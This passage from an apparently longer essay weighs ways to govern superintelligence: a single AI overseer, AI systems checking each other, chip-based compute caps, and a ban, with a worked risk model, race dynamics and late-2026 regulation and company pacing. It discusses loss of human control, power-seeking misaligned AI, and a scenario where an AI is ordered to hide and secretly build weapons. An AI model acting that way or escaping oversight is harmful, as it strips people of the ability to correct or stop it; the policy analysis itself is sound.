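The main weakness is speed. *Control Inversion* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, describes a hypothetical chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate, so the company does almost a year of work in what feels to the executive like a week. If AI systems worked that much faster than officials, they would do 25 years of work during a six-month government inquiry.

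Officials could keep up by letting their tools make more of the decisions, but then the tools would gradually become the regulator. Companies are tempted to do the same. Turchin and colleagues cite the writer Gwern's argument that tools become more efficient when they can act by themselves, which creates constant pressure to turn them into agents.

### AI systems that check one another

A network of AIs would be less vulnerable to a mistake in any one system. Turchin and colleagues think it could also provide effective protection against a single rogue AI, because the network would be far more intelligent. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a broader system of checks and balances among four kinds of actor in society, including AI.

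*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people or avoid them. Powerful agents that can hurt each other often settle into a balance. But this depends on people still being able to hurt the AI systems, which the lion comparison calls into question. A balance among AI systems needn't protect anyone else, just as two armies can deter each other while camping on the same farmer's field.

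The balance may not last either. The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which many people control AI systems that reliably follow orders and can improve themselves. Even if everyone prefers peace, whoever attacks first could tell an AI to hide, build factories in secret and develop new weapons, and would probably win, leaving nobody able to punish the attack afterwards.

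The risk of an attack therefore rises with the number of people in control. If each of nine people had an independent 1% chance of ordering an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 9%. With a hundred people, it would be about 63%. According to the post, nuclear deterrence has worked so far, but with only nine participants. The least scrupulous person is also the most likely to attack first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

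One commenter objects that if attacking first works so well, the first group with such an AI could use that advantage to stop everyone else from building one, and the dangerous period would never begin. The reply is that this could be bloody even if it succeeded, and that the worst group might do it. After the discussion, the post's author came to expect the first groups to try it anyway, which would in effect mean building an overseer in a hurry.

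The AI systems would also have to differ, because the debate experiments showed that copies of one model are poor at correcting each other.

### Locks with no AI in charge

Some limits need very little intelligence to enforce. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train or run any AI system, enforced partly through security features built into the chips. Its example caps are 10^27 arithmetic operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running. A computer running at the maximum speed would take about four months to reach the training cap.

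Large clusters of chips would report their use and need regular permission from a remote controller to continue computing. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce the scheme through those companies. A device that counts operations and blocks any beyond a set limit doesn't have to interpret what the AI is thinking.

Supporters of the overseer proposal want to prove that the overseer is safe before they launch it. People, or a simple program they trust, would have to check that proof, so a weak checker would decide whether a superintelligence may run. If weak checkers can do that, governments could require the same proof from every other powerful AI system, and they may not need the overseer. Otherwise, nobody can prove that the overseer is safe.

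Supporters could reply that a proof might take so much work that people could produce one for a single system but not for hundreds. That would be a reason to build very few such systems, though not necessarily to put one of them in charge of the world. Supporters could also say that somebody has to deal with people who refuse to use the locks. This reply is stronger, but customs officers, inspectors and courts can do much of that work as long as the holdouts are human organisations that need rare chips. A superintelligence would have a clearer advantage once a rogue superintelligence existed, but the locks are supposed to prevent that.

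The main weakness of locks is that they limit computing power, which is only roughly related to danger. As training methods become more efficient, a project can do more without exceeding the cap. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate, but someone would have to notice the improvement, and a company might keep it secret.

### Not building superintelligence

Aguirre wants to use such caps to keep people from building superintelligence at all. He distinguishes three properties of an AI system: autonomy, generality and intelligence. People can manage systems with one or two of these properties, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which is highly intelligent but narrow and passive. He wants to "close the gates" to systems that combine all three at or above the level of human experts.

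*Keep the Future Human* combines four measures:

- Companies would have to account for the computing power they use.
- Laws and chips would cap it.
- Companies that built highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems would be liable for the harm they caused, even if they had been careful.
- The requirements would become stricter as systems became more dangerous, and the most capable would need approval before training.

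The case for waiting is that people may never get another chance if they rush to build superintelligence and lose control of it. If they delay until they know how to make it safe, most of them still get its benefits later. Aguirre admits that cures for some diseases would take longer, which would harm people who are ill now, but he expects narrower tools to provide most of what people want.

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that people would lose control. Meaningful control would require being able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that this is essentially unattainable for three reasons. First, people would be in conflict with a faster and better strategist. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would think too quickly and in too much depth for anyone to supervise it meaningfully.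 Third, competition pushes companies to hand over more decisions.

Only the claim about conflict resembles the lion argument. The claim about speed applies even if the system is friendly, and the claim about competition would apply to much weaker AI. Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, wrote in *Import AI 435* (2025) that the paper "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

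Aguirre sometimes writes as if control were impossible in principle, which the evidence doesn't establish. *Control Inversion* says that formally verified systems, developed with extreme care, might in theory make control possible. But his policy doesn't depend on control being impossible, because there is already good reason to wait if control isn't reliable enough.

The main weakness of a ban is that it would be hard to enforce. Turchin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a United Nations agency able to enforce one would need to act faster than nuclear inspectors do and be able to use force, which would make it in effect a world government for AI. Such an agency could become oppressive too. But it would be staffed by people whom governments could replace, and its main job would be to find large data centres, which is much easier than governing a superintelligence.

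### A simple risk model

It helps to put numbers on the choice. The ones below are illustrative, and anyone who disagrees with them can substitute their own.

Take ten independent projects, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Now add an overseer that removes 90% of each project's risk if it works. Each project then has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the ten together have about 4.9%. But the overseer may itself have a fatal flaw that leads to a catastrophe. If the chance of that is *f*, the total risk is

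*f* + (1 − *f*) × *W*

where *W* is the risk that remains under a working overseer. In general, *W* = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))^*n* for *n* projects that each have a risk *p*, when the overseer removes a share *r* of it. With *f* at 10%, the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.049, or about 14%, which is much better than 40%.

The overseer breaks even with an alternative whose total risk is *A* when

*f* = (*A* − *W*) / (1 − *W*)

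Using the overseer is safer than doing nothing if the chance that it is fatally flawed is below about 37%. People would therefore be slightly safer with it even if that chance were one in three.

Human rules alone are another alternative to the overseer, though its defenders often compare it only with doing nothing. If the rules cut each project's risk to 1%, the total risk falls to 9.6%, below the overseer's 14%, and the break-even point drops to about 5%. If the overseer worked on top of those rules and removed 90% of the remaining risk, the break-even point would be just under 9%.

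Nobody knows whether human rules could cut the risk that far. If they only cut each project's risk to 4%, the break-even point would be about 30%, so the case for an overseer depends heavily on how well ordinary regulation works. It also depends on the number of projects, since the break-even point compared with doing nothing is 13% with three projects and 90% with fifty. Anything that keeps the number of projects small, such as a limited supply of chips, makes an overseer less attractive.

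Testing alone could not show that an overseer's chance of a fatal flaw is even as low as 5%. Builders would need about 60 launches of comparable overseers without a failure, and they would get only one.

The model also assumes that projects fail independently. They might not, because companies copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff. In the extreme case, all ten projects have the same hidden flaw, so either all cause a catastrophe or none does.

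| Arrangement | Total risk if failures are independent | Total risk if the projects fail together |
|---|---|---|
| No overseer and no new rules | 40% | 5% |
| Overseer with a 10% chance of a fatal flaw | 14% | 10.5% |
| Human rules that cut each project's risk to 1% | 9.6% | 1% |

When the projects fail together, the overseer doubles the risk compared with doing nothing, because its 10% chance of a flaw is larger than the danger it removes. The break-even chance of a flaw falls to about 4.5% compared with doing nothing and 0.5% compared with human rules.

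The overseer's builders might also use the same training methods as everyone else. If the overseer fails in exactly the cases where the other projects would have failed, the risk is 5% with or without it.

The model treats every catastrophe as equally bad and final. An overseer that permanently stopped people from governing themselves would be a disaster, but perhaps not as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is worse should accept a somewhat higher chance of that kind of flaw in an overseer.

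### The overseer has to come first

An overseer must be running before anyone builds the systems it would have to stop, so its builders would be in a race. Suppose they think the overseer has a 20% chance of a fatal flaw today and that another year of testing would cut this to 10%. They also think there is a 30% chance that a rival will launch a superintelligence during that year, with a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does. If we ignore the risks that would remain under a working overseer, launching now has a 20% risk of catastrophe and waiting has a 22% risk (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1).

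Builders who care only about safety would launch now, even though they know the overseer isn't ready. Their rivals can do the same calculation. When each side sees the other hurrying, it thinks it is more likely to lose the race, so waiting looks even worse. If both could commit to the extra year, the risk would fall to 10%.

The proposal would also give the winner of an AI race more power. Turchin and colleagues warn that a race is more dangerous when everyone believes the winner takes everything, and an overseer would make that belief largely correct. Rivals would have reason to fear the overseer even if it worked perfectly. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that people who controlled an aligned AGI could take control of humanity, and suggests that plausibly no human can be trusted with so much power.

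Other countries might respond to an overseer project with sabotage. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* discusses a proposal for countries to deter each other by threatening to disable any project that gets close to superintelligence, and an overseer would be an obvious target.

Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* argues against a similar plan, the "entente", which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had supported. A coalition of democracies would develop powerful AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries, gain military superiority, and then share the benefits with countries that joined it. Tegmark calls the result a "suicide race" because, if nobody knows how to control the AI, both sides lose when either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser.

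He recommends that the United States and China each adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines. Both could then prosper from tool AI and press other countries to follow. Neither would need a treaty before acting. But the plan works only if each government believes it would lose control of a superintelligence. A government that gave itself an 80% chance of keeping control might still think the race worth winning.

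One reader of the essay objected that the winning move is to agree, which is different from refusing to play, and that treaty-making has failed for both nuclear weapons and the climate. Another thought the dispute depends on whether losing control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule.

The second objection explains why well-informed people can disagree so strongly. Suppose racing raises the chance of losing control by 20 percentage points. Someone who thinks racing would cut the chance of permanent authoritarian rule from 50% to 20%, a drop of 30 points, may favour the race. Someone who puts that chance at only 10% could expect racing to lower it by 10 points at most. An overseer wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because one that enforced a single government's values could itself become a permanent authoritarian ruler.

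### What is in place in late 2026

Nobody has built an AI overseer, and human regulation of AI has only just begun. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

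Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

These duties will give officials information they have lacked, but the penalties are light. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

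Amodei now wants stronger rules. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down so that safety work can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, and giving the government the power to block dangerous models. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

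Anthropic has already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and no incident prompted it. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

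Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect little from it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in their model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. If the company did this throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would delay by about four weeks the arrival of AI that can do nearly all office work. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay it by three and a half to five months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while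 driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. Lifland and his colleagues would pause research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They think that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If they are right, one company or country can't gain enough time by delaying alone.

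Progress has meanwhile become faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated in November that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

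In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expects from future models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how much outside checkers depend on the companies they check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it could help other developers move faster, so competition was already limiting what the public could learn about the race. At twice the earlier pace, each annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028 would have to cover what used to be two years of progress.
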